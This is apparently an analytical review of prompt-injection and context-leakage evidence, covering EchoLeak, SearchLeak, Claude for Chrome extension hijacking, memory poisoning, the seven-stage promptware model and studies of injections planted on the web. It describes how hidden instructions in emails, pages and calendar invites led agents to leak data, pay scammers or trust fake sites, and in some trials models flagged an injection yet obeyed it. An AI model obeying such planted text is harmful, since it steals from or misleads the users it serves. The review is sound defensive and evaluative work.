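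Some developers publish their system prompts, so extracting the same text from their products is no longer an attack. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has posted prompts for its chatbot Grok online.

OWASP's broader 2026 category, hidden context exposure, matters because an attacker may learn more from the rest of the context than from the system prompt. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of an attacker who obtains only the descriptions of an assistant's tools. The descriptions contain no passwords, but the attacker can use them to learn which tools to target and what inputs those tools accept.

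Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's new advice that developers assume "hidden context is discoverable". According to the OWASP entry, exposure makes other attacks worse, and its severity ranges from informational to critical. By this standard, many of the 1,064 leaks were probably informational, while leaking a working access key could be critical. In OWASP's 2026 announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends enforceable limits on what AI systems can access and do, much as David C did.

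Yang and colleagues take leaks more seriously. They regard system prompts as valuable intellectual property and point to reported cases in which a leak helped an attacker steal data. Their argument is strongest for companies whose main product is the prompt. OWASP's advice doesn't help these companies much, because they can't move the instructions that define the assistant's behaviour out of the model's context.

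Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave the researchers bounty acknowledgements. The other four platforms assigned no severity rating.

According to OpenAI's public policy, model safety issues don't fit well in a bug bounty program, where a company pays people who report security flaws, because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is reasonable for the model itself, since a patch for one extraction request leaves countless others. But it doesn't apply to a key in a system prompt, which the developer can cancel in minutes.

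The vendors may therefore agree about the facts and differ mainly about what a bounty is for. A vendor that gives a leak a medium rating treats it as harm that the platform should reduce, even if it can't eliminate the cause. OpenAI's policy limits bounties to problems with a definite fix. Developers didn't learn from either approach that users could read their prompts, which was what they most needed to know. Many of the developers who replied to Yang and colleagues were surprised to learn this, and some then removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys.

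### From app stores to hospitals and banks

An app-store assistant is a poor proxy for a hospital's or bank's system. OpenAI's store sorts custom GPTs into categories such as writing, lifestyle, programming and education, but has none for medicine or banking. People without programming experience can publish a custom GPT, whereas a bank would normally have security staff review its assistant before customers could use it.

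However, professional development doesn't seem to keep prompts secret. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe public collections of prompts extracted from more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor, Devin and Replit. They also cite HouYi, a 2023 study in which researchers attacked 36 commercial applications and found 31 vulnerable. The successful attacks included prompt theft, and ten vendors confirmed the problems.

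An assistant that refuses to repeat its prompt may still reveal other information in its context. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) describes research by Akamai on more than 170 real-world assistants. Some resisted direct requests for sensitive information but revealed which tools they had or what they were allowed to do. The article doesn't give a count of those that did so, and Akamai sells a product that detects this kind of probing.

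A bank also has protections that a hobbyist in an app store usually lacks. It can require customers to log in, limit how many messages they send, filter the assistant's answers and investigate suspicious accounts. Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker could send unlimited requests. In Deep and colleagues' test, the more durable defences withstood more than 2,000 messages before the attacker obtained all the secrets. A bank that monitored its assistant would have a good chance of noticing so many attempts from one customer.

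The app-store results are therefore better evidence about whether an attacker could extract a bank's prompt than about what the prompt would contain. A determined customer would probably succeed. But a competent development team would keep access keys on the bank's own servers rather than in the prompt, so the 1.6% rate for access secrets may be too high for banks.

For a hospital, the 4.7% of leaking applications that exposed knowledge base content may be more relevant. If the hospital's assistant can retrieve only the logged-in patient's records, she can extract little beyond her own information. If its context also includes letters about other patients, the same attack breaches medical confidentiality. The hospital can find out which is the case without running an attack, by checking what its software puts in the context.

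## Vulnerabilities reported in production systems

In June 2025 Microsoft published a security advisory for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. An outsider could have used the flaw to steal a company's data by sending one email to one employee. Researchers have also reported flaws in AI products from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and other companies. These case reports are the clearest proof that prompt injection works against named commercial products, but they can't show how often attackers attempt it or succeed.

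### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and can read the emails and files its user can read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024.

Aim Security, an AI security startup, found a flaw in Copilot and named it EchoLeak. In the attack Aim demonstrated, an outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. When Copilot reads the email, it follows the instructions, picks out sensitive information and sends it to the attacker's server. Copilot's answer doesn't mention the email, so the employee is unlikely to work out what happened.

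EchoLeak is a zero-click attack, which means the victim only has to use the product normally. Sources differ on whether the attacker had to wait for the employee to use Copilot. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot retrieved the email when the employee asked it a question. If so, an employee who never used Copilot was safe. Goldman (2025) instead writes in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Copilot scanned the employee's email in the background.

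Aim Labs, a startup's research team, explains in its *EchoLeak* summary that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved. The team thinks Copilot's default settings very likely left customers at risk. A company could have configured Copilot to ignore outside email, but then Copilot couldn't have helped anyone with it.

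Microsoft had already set up three defenses against attacks of this kind. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limited which addresses the page could contact. All three failed in turn. The filter and the browser rule were ordinary software, which security experts generally trust more than a model's judgement. EchoLeak shows that limits enforced by ordinary software can also have gaps, especially in a product with as many connections as Copilot.

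Aim's researchers spent about three months studying how Copilot worked, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. It then fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft and Aim both made the flaw public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that five months was unusually long for a fix, and that it took that long partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new type of flaw.

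The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the service, but outsiders can't easily check. Victims would also be unlikely to report an attack that hides its source.

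Researchers had already demonstrated data theft through prompt injection from Bing Chat in 2023 and from Slack's assistant in 2024, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. Aim Labs makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, describing EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on a widely used AI product that didn't depend on specific user behaviour or restrict which data could leak.

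### SearchLeak and the meaning of severity scores

A year later the data security company Varonis found another way to steal data through Copilot. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search feature in Copilot's enterprise version. This time the victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so neither she nor her company's link-checking software had much reason to distrust it. After the click, Copilot searched her data and sent what it found to the attacker.

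SearchLeak combined one weakness specific to AI with two types of web bug that programmers have known about for years. The attack needed all three, so fixing either web bug through ordinary security work would have stopped it, even if the model still confused data with instructions.

Varonis lists login codes, emails, meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans among the data at risk. Its published example takes only the title of one email, but even that can be serious because some titles contain a login code that the attacker could use to get into another account. The other data was at risk because Copilot could search whatever the employee had access to.

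Microsoft published its advisory for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published its report. Microsoft said it had already fully mitigated the flaw and knew of no exploitation. It rated the flaw "critical", its highest severity rating, but gave it a score of 6.5, which is medium on the standard scale.

The components of these scores explain much of the difference between SearchLeak's 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3. A third flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-26164, became public in May 2026 with a score of 7.5, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Its base ratings match SearchLeak's except that the victim doesn't have to do anything, so the click that SearchLeak requires accounts for a full point. EchoLeak also needed no click, but it scored higher still. Lutra Security's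 *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that this was because Microsoft judged that EchoLeak could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and let an attacker alter some data.

These scores measure how severe a flaw is if exploited and how easy it would be to exploit in principle. They don't measure how many people will try. SearchLeak's lower score also doesn't mean it was much safer, since employees routinely click on links to Microsoft's services.

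### The four findings of July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) presents four pieces of research as signs of one underlying problem. They provide quite different evidence, and only one reports a flaw in a named product.

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model use websites on the user's behalf. Manifold Security found that another extension could make Claude start one of nine built-in tasks, including tasks that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Claude for Chrome didn't check that the request had come from the user.

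The attack requires the victim to have a malicious extension with access to Claude's website. The attacker can't write new instructions for Claude, because Anthropic restricted outside requests to the nine tasks after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. By default, the user still has to approve the task. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 with that approval step and 9.6 for users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode.

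According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold classifies the flaw as indirect prompt injection. This stretches the term, because the model only receives a prompt that Anthropic wrote. It is more clearly a confused deputy problem, which is how the security company LayerX described ClaudeBleed. The attack worked with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, so switching to a model that resists injection better wouldn't have helped.

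Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May 2026. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". Anthropic marked its internal ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold checked a version eight releases newer than the one it first reported and found the vulnerable code unchanged.

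The Hacker News then unpacked the new version and confirmed that the vulnerable code was still there. It could check this because users install the extension on their computers, whereas Copilot's code runs on Microsoft's servers, where journalists can't inspect it. As of 14 July, Anthropic hadn't released a patch, and The Hacker News found no advisory or CVE entry.

In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that rogue extensions could manipulate the AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

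The other three July findings need different labels:

- One team tested whether an email could plant a false memory in a personal agent. The email passed the spam filter, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions without warning the user. This was a controlled test using the researchers' own accounts.
- Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep tampered with the training of an open-weight model so that it would write insecure code. It took about an hour and cost less than £75. This is a serious problem for anyone who downloads models, but it isn't prompt injection, because the attacker changes the model itself.
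- PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Slack. Its study didn't attack anything.

PromptArmor's study helps in judging how long a case report stays useful. Over six weeks, 931 of the connectors changed, and their makers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. The Dropbox connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could destroy data rose from zero to four. An assistant that a company tested in June may therefore have been able to do considerably more damage by August, even if the company changed nothing.

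### From prompt leakage to wider compromise

Most of the app-store assistants that leaked their system prompts exposed little else. Some product flaws are worse because the same weakness lets an attacker both read the hidden context and override or change it.

An early example is CVE-2024-5184, a vulnerability in EmailGPT, a service that helped people write emails in Gmail. Researchers at the software company Synopsys disclosed in June 2024 that a user could get the service to reveal its built-in prompts or follow the user's instructions instead. The developers hadn't replied after 90 days, so Synopsys advised people to remove the application.

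The leaked prompts were mostly a sign that a user could take over the service. Such a user could also run up the developers' bill with the model's supplier. But the attacker was the user, and the published description doesn't show that one user could read another's email. A company whose assistant has leaked its prompt should therefore check what else the same user could have made it do, without assuming that other users' data was exposed.

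Researchers showed in August 2025 that instructions hidden in source code could get into the long-term memory of Windsurf, an AI coding assistant. Windsurf adds this memory to its context in every later session, so an attacker could keep stealing data long after the developer had closed the file. Brodt and colleagues found the same weakness in a September 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory.

Windsurf's case shows why OWASP was right to widen its category from system prompts to hidden context. A developer can rewrite a system prompt that an attacker has read, but a user may never find out that an attacker has written to their assistant's memory, because few people check what their assistant has stored about them.

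### Promptware and its seven stages

EchoLeak and the Windsurf flaw each involved several steps. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues argued that attacks like these have become a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They reviewed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and divided the attacks into seven stages. The counts below are totals of the stages in their list of cases.

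| Stage | What happens | Cases that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text gets into the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's refusals or other restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out which files and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays somewhere the application will read it again | 17 |
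| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, agents or applications | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data | 36 |

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 cases has more than five. An August 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant is one of those with five. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation containing instructions (initial access). The instructions got past the assistant's restrictions (privilege escalation) and stayed in the calendar until the assistant read them (persistence). The assistant then used its permissions to control other applications (lateral movement), which let the attacker operate smart home devices and secretly watch the victim through Zoom (actions on objective).

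#### Whether attacks are becoming more elaborate

The review's main empirical claim is that attacks have come to include more stages over time, but its totals are inconsistent. The abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while the introduction reports at least 15. The individual entries add up to 22, of which 15 date from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction's figure seems to cover only that period.

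| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 (0%) | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 4.0 |

Most of the increase occurred between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure is based on only three cases. The increase since then is so small that if three of the recent cases had one stage fewer, the share with four or more stages would be slightly lower than in 2024.

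Some of the stages are also easy to reach. Brodt and colleagues count EchoLeak as persistent because the malicious email sat in a mailbox where Copilot could find it, as any email does. They call this retrieval-dependent persistence and distinguish it from the stronger kind in the Windsurf attack, where the instructions entered the assistant's memory. If the weaker kind didn't count, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17.

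A more basic objection is that many of the 36 cases are, by the review's own descriptions, researchers' demonstrations. Some don't even involve a specific product. The review lists the target of Morris II, a self-copying attack from March 2024, only as "email assistants". It credits the Freysa case of November 2024 with the first real financial loss, in which someone talked an AI agent into transferring $47,000 in cryptocurrency. But Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try to talk the agent into transferring the money.

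This matters for the trend because researchers choose what to demonstrate. In early 2023, getting a chatbot to follow instructions on a web page was enough to attract attention. By 2025, researchers who wanted attention needed a more impressive demonstration, such as an attack that spread by itself. Brodt and colleagues also selected prominent cases, not a representative sample. The number of stages could therefore have risen even if criminals' methods had stayed the same.

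The review is more convincing about what the products can now do. The 2023 cases targeted chatbots and search tools, whereas seven of the 21 most recent cases involve coding assistants. In August 2025, for instance, researchers showed that a planted instruction could make GitHub Copilot run the attacker's code on a developer's computer (CVE-2025-53773). An attacker who can run code on the computer can install ordinary malware and no longer needs the language model. Demonstrations are good evidence for this kind of claim because they show how much damage a product's permissions allow.

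### What a case report can prove

A case report can show that a particular product was exploitable on a particular date. The EchoLeak and SearchLeak reports both do this, because Microsoft confirmed the flaws and published its own entries for them. These reports are stronger evidence about live products than a controlled test, because the researchers had to defeat the real product's safeguards.

It is much harder to learn from case reports how common such flaws are. Researchers have little reason to publish when they fail to break a product, so nobody knows how many products they tested. Aim spent about three months studying one assistant. If another team had spent as long on a competing assistant and found nothing, the public would probably never have heard of it.

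Nor do the published accounts of EchoLeak and SearchLeak give an attack success rate, which a company would need to estimate its losses.

The people who write these reports have interests that may affect what they say. Aim and Varonis sell protection against the kinds of attack they describe, and Aim Labs recommends its own product right after saying that publicly available ones don't work. Vendors would rather report that nobody was harmed. When the finder and the vendor agree that a flaw exists, that is the most trustworthy part of a report. Claims about how much an attacker could have stolen, or whether anyone did, usually depend on one side's word.

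A case report is weak evidence of how a product behaves after a fix. Microsoft can patch Copilot for all its customers at once, so EchoLeak is not evidence that the same email would work today. Vendors can also announce a fix too early, as happened with Claude for Chrome.

### When flaws return after a fix

Microsoft's Copilot products have had a series of flaws that exposed information. Brodt and colleagues list one for August 2024 and date another, Reprompt, to January 2026.

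| Became public | Flaw | Product | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Attack through a malicious email | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Login codes |
| June 2025 | EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Anything in Copilot's context |
| January 2026 | Reprompt | Copilot Personal | The user's personal data |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-26164 | Business Chat in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Unspecified information |
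| June 2026 | SearchLeak | Enterprise Search in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Emails, calendar entries and files |

Microsoft has published an advisory for at least one more information disclosure flaw in Copilot, CVE-2026-24301, and again told customers they didn't need to do anything.

The list doesn't show that any particular patch failed. "Copilot" is the name of several products, and the brief public record for CVE-2026-26164 doesn't establish that prompt injection was involved. The link between Reprompt and SearchLeak is more informative. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on the personal version of Copilot that also needed just one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Varonis tried the same entry point on the enterprise version and was surprised that it worked there too, despite that version's additional safeguards.

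This pattern fits Willison's observation that vendors usually close only the route the data took. Microsoft's first attempt to fix EchoLeak turned up further problems, and LayerX found that Anthropic's first fix for ClaudeBleed was incomplete. Both companies had skilled security teams and detailed reports. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would require a redesign or extra controls around each agent.

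Part of the pattern has less worrying explanations. Copilot is popular and has access to valuable data, so it attracts more researchers than an obscure product would. Microsoft also publishes CVE entries for flaws it has already fixed on its own servers, which it says it does for transparency. By contrast, the Claude for Chrome flaw had no CVE entry in July 2026, even though the vulnerable code was still in use. Ranking products by their number of CVE entries therefore penalises the vendors that are most open about their mistakes.

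According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft responded to EchoLeak by giving customers options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain situations. This removes one of the three conditions for data theft in Willison's "lethal trifecta", so it should also block undiscovered attacks that arrive in those messages. However, it makes Copilot less useful to anyone who works with people outside the company.

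A bank that uses Copilot can't know how many flaws like EchoLeak and SearchLeak remain. Those two could only reach data that the targeted employee was allowed to open, so the bank can limit its losses from the next flaw by giving each employee access only to the files they need.

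## Attacks observed on the open web and in company traffic

Thousands of public web pages contain instructions meant for AI systems. Most are pranks, advertising or attempts to keep bots away, but a few try to steal data, take payments or delete files. Google and three security companies published studies of such pages in 2026, and none of the four confirmed that an attack had harmed anyone.

An indirect prompt injection does harm only if someone plants an instruction, an AI system reads it, and the system follows it. A scan of the web can find planted instructions but can't show whether any AI system has read them. Reports of attacks "in the wild" often don't separate these steps, so readers could easily mistake attempts for successful attacks.

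### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026 Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots. Each snapshot contains 2–3 billion pages, mostly static ones from the English-speaking web, including blogs and forums.

The researchers first searched for phrases that are common in prompt injections. Most matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini, Google's own model, judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it seemed out of place on the page. People then reviewed the results. This method can miss injections with unusual wording, but those it finds are probably genuine.

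Most of the injections fell into six categories:

- Pranks try to make an assistant do something silly, such as change its tone.
- Guidance asks assistants to add useful context when they summarise the page.
- Search promotion tries to get assistants to recommend one business over others. An automated marketing tool seems to have written one of the more elaborate examples.
- Deterrence tells AI agents to stay away. One site sends them to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their resources.
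- Theft tries to get private data out of the assistant.
- Destruction tries to make the assistant delete the files on its user's computer.

The malicious injections were crude. Google found only a few that aimed at theft, and the example it published came from a site owner running an experiment. Google thought the file-deletion instructions were unlikely to work.

By then, researchers had publicly demonstrated much more sophisticated data theft from Copilot and other products. Google found no significant number of pages that used such methods. It attributes this to attackers weighing effort against reward, since injections used to be difficult to write and AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even when they followed the injected instructions. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and criminals automate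 their work.

#### What a 32% increase means

Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It interprets this as growing interest in these attacks.

However, Google didn't publish the number of malicious pages in either month. A 32% increase could be a rise from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000, which would be hard to dismiss. Google also didn't say whether it counted pages or websites, or whether it adjusted for differences between the snapshots. If it counted pages, a single site that added the same hidden line to all its pages could account for much of the rise.

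### How common injections are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the kind of count that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 possible injections. They confirmed 12,075 of these by manual review, on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

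That is about one page in 124,000, so such pages are still rare, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. The true number is higher, since the search could find only explicit text in known patterns.

The total depends heavily on the unit of counting, with 9,676 pages but only 285 hosts. On one site, 359 pages carried the same instruction to send users to a particular address. Counting by page makes this 359 cases, although it probably reflects one person's decision.

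Website operators had planted 81% of the injections on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that third parties had placed on the site, such as job advertisements, and only 2% were in comments and similar posts by users.

Khodayari and colleagues then added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. Here are some of the aims they identified (one injection can have several):

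| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Make it run a destructive command | 157 |
| Obtain its system prompt or other secrets | 13 |

The researchers classify the garbage category as offensive, but its main targets are programs that copy websites' content. Many of the site owners behind these injections may only want such programs to leave their sites alone. Theft, the aim that would worry a bank most, accounts for fewer than one in a thousand injections.

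To test whether the injections work, the researchers chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

Models obeyed injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received only the page's plain text, and 1.1% of the time when they received its HTML code, which can show that a passage is hidden from human readers. The small models obeyed most often, at 8% on plain text. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

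The low rates are partly misleading because some models failed on long pages before producing a usable summary. The test also measured only what models wrote, not what an agent with access to email or payments would do. But it suggests that most injections now on the web would fail against most models.

### The cases that security companies chose to publish

The security companies' reports are more alarming than Google's, partly because they describe selected cases. The companies also sell protection against these attacks.

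#### Forcepoint's ten websites

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which Sewani published in the same week as Google's study, describes ten live websites that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found. One contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to delete files that may be backups, and a third to provide a secret access key.

Several of the others look harmless. One is a request for a poem about corn. Another is a request to credit a blogger by name and mention cows repeatedly. A third has the internal label "AI funnies". The label seems more likely to be accurate than to be cover in case someone inspects the code, which is how Sewani interprets it. Even the request for an access key may be part of a puzzle, because it mentions a "flag", the term hacking competitions use for the hidden text players must find.

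Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but doesn't document any AI system that took such an action. Sewani also suggests that similar wording on several sites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of the injections they collected, but they saw no evidence of coordination. People may just be copying a line they saw elsewhere.

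#### Unit 42's twelve cases and a scam advertisement

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that attackers were using indirect injection. Its best evidence is an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. The page contains 24 attempts, hidden in different ways, to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the ad.

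This attack is more serious than anything Google described. Its author could obviously make money from it and put real effort into getting past filters. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed advertising reviewer.

The report's twelve other cases range from a fake betting site with instructions for AI systems to recommend it to a personal blog with instructions to output the word "cabbage" five million times. Four try to make an agent pay for a subscription, make a donation, buy a pair of running shoes or transfer $5,000.

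Unit 42 rates each case by what would happen if the attack succeeded, not by how likely that is. A short hidden comment that asks an agent to delete its database counts as critical, even if no sensible developer would let a web-browsing agent do that. Of the injections in the company's data, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. The report doesn't give the total number of injections, so these percentages have the same problem as Google's 32%.

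#### Zscaler's payment scam

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in early July 2026, describes two campaigns that were clearly meant to deceive. In one, a website poses as software documentation. A coding agent that searches for help with an error may find the site, where hidden text presents buying a $3 developer licence as the solution. The agent can pay by card or send a similar amount of cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet, and receives a fake access key in return.

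The company built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a closed environment without real money. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Meta's Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest attack success rate in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest.

The other campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Hidden text told AI systems that the fake site was the official one. No model accepted this when it could also see the real DeBank site. Without the real site to compare, the fake one fooled GPT-5.4 in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. An application that checks addresses against a trusted list would presumably resist this attack much better than one that relies on search results alone.

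The tests show only what could happen to a carelessly built agent, though Zscaler says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's wallet had received payments, which is the best hint of actual victims, but they were larger than the amounts the payment scam asks for, and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier attacks. The scam's website also shows its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an AI agent had sent it.

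An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. The entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (OECD, 2026), is labelled as AI-generated, and Zscaler's own report does not confirm any losses. Anyone counting incidents from databases like this one should check the original reports first.

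The companies' lists also overlap. The site that requests $5,000 appears in both Sewani's report and Unit 42's, and the running-shoe site appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's, so adding the totals would count these sites twice. Comparing the lists can also show that a case is more serious than it first seemed. Zscaler linked the running-shoe site, which tries to sell shoes to AI agents and looks like a joke on its own, to ten code repositories that the payment scammer uses to promote similar sites.

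### Injection attempts in company traffic

Security companies can also look for injections in the prompts that their customers' staff and software send to AI systems. This data is closer to real use than a web scan, because the text in a prompt is being sent to a model.

*AI Security Report 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) says that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. In May they approached 1% of all prompts the security company observed. If the fivefold rise refers to their share of prompts, the share in March was about 0.2%.

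There are several reasons not to use the 1% figure to estimate how many malicious prompts a particular company receives, such as about 1,000 a day for a bank whose assistant handles 100,000. Check Point Research treats length as a sign of indirect injection because text planted in documents and web pages tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat, but some long prompts could be direct attacks, tests by a company's own security staff or false alarms. In its summary, Check Point doesn't report how many prompts or customers it observed, so a few unusual customers might account for much of the change. Two months is also a short time in which to establish a trend.

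The figure is over a thousand times the share of web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found injections. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for prompts and the other is for pages. But it suggests that Check Point is either detecting attacks that mostly don't come from the public web or using a much broader definition of an attack. A breakdown by source would help settle this, as would a count of how many detected prompts changed what an AI system did.

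### Tools for sale to criminals

Criminals have started to sell tools for indirect injection. IT Brief New Zealand reports that researchers at the email security company Proofpoint saw subscriptions advertised from around $150 a month. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the tools hide instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. PDFs, emails and invitations are much better ways to reach a particular company than a web page that its agents may never visit.

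An advertisement for an injection tool doesn't show that the tool works or that anyone has bought it. Some buyers may be disappointed, as buyers of criminal chatbots were. Sellers promoted WormGPT and its imitators as AI systems without restrictions, but according to Check Point Research, users found them technically weak and most serious criminals went back to mainstream models. A later breach of WormGPT exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers.

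Proofpoint says that criminals have shifted toward attacking AI systems less than many security leaders expected. This assessment deserves some weight because Proofpoint would benefit if its customers believed the shift had already happened. It speculates that criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well, but it expects more attempts as companies deploy more AI applications.

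The trade in jailbreaks seems more developed. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes criminal forums with channels devoted to jailbreaking, and sellers who offer access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Check Point Research found forums selling jailbreaks as configuration files for coding agents. The agent reads the file at the start of every session, so the criminal doesn't have to repeat the jailbreak. But buyers want jailbreaks for AI systems they use themselves, so this trade is weak evidence of the danger to a bank's assistant.

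### How many attacks reached a victim

This table separates what each source found from what it can show about the later steps.

| Source | What people had planted | Whether AI systems read and followed it | Whether harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Six kinds of injection, no total published | Not tested | No victim reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections | 81 of 5,200 laboratory trials | Not measured |
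| Sewani | Injections on ten websites | No case documented | No victim documented |
| Unit 42 | Twelve cases and one scam advertisement | No case documented | No victim documented |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns | 4 of 26 models paid and 2 of 26 trusted a fake site, all in tests | No victim confirmed |
| Check Point Research | Malicious text in nearly 1% of observed prompts | Detected on its way to a model, result not given | Not measured |

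None of the attacks that Google, Sewani, Unit 42 and Zscaler describe has a confirmed victim. Indirect injection may still have harmed someone by December 2026, since the four studies all date from July or earlier and none surveyed companies about losses.

There is some evidence that agents inside companies act on instructions they find online. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that agents had done this on corporate networks. Researchers had found 120 domains with unclaimed references in their llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide AI systems. A criminal could exploit these references, and an agent that followed them might install malware. The article presents theft by this route as a possibility, not as something that has happened.

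Jailbreaks, by contrast, have been used in attacks with real victims. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers jailbroke Claude Code and used it to do most of the work. Check Point Research describes a later breach of several Mexican government agencies, in which the attacker put hacking instructions in a configuration file for a coding agent. In both cases the attackers bypassed the safeguards of an AI system they were using themselves, so the victims would have been just as exposed if they had never used AI.

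### What these studies can't see

The web scans cover the places that are easiest to search, and the most dangerous attacks probably happen elsewhere. Common Crawl leaves out most social media because it skips pages that require a login. Google says people have also observed prompt injections on social media, and it plans a separate study of them. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, a harmless page.

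Private email is a more serious gap, because scans of the public web don't cover it. A thief who wants to rob the bank's customers would do better to email them fake invoices containing instructions for their assistants than to publish the instructions on a website and hope the assistants find them. The email provider might detect the invoices, but a message written to look like ordinary business could get past its filters, as the one in the EchoLeak demonstration did.

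Even the victim may not recognise an injection. Suppose the bank's assistant reads a fake invoice and pays the wrong account. The bank's records show a payment that the assistant requested with the customer's permission. Unless the bank has kept the text the model read and the tool calls it made, investigators can't easily tell this apart from ordinary invoice fraud, in which the customer herself believes the invoice. They would probably record it as fraud, so it wouldn't be counted as a prompt injection.

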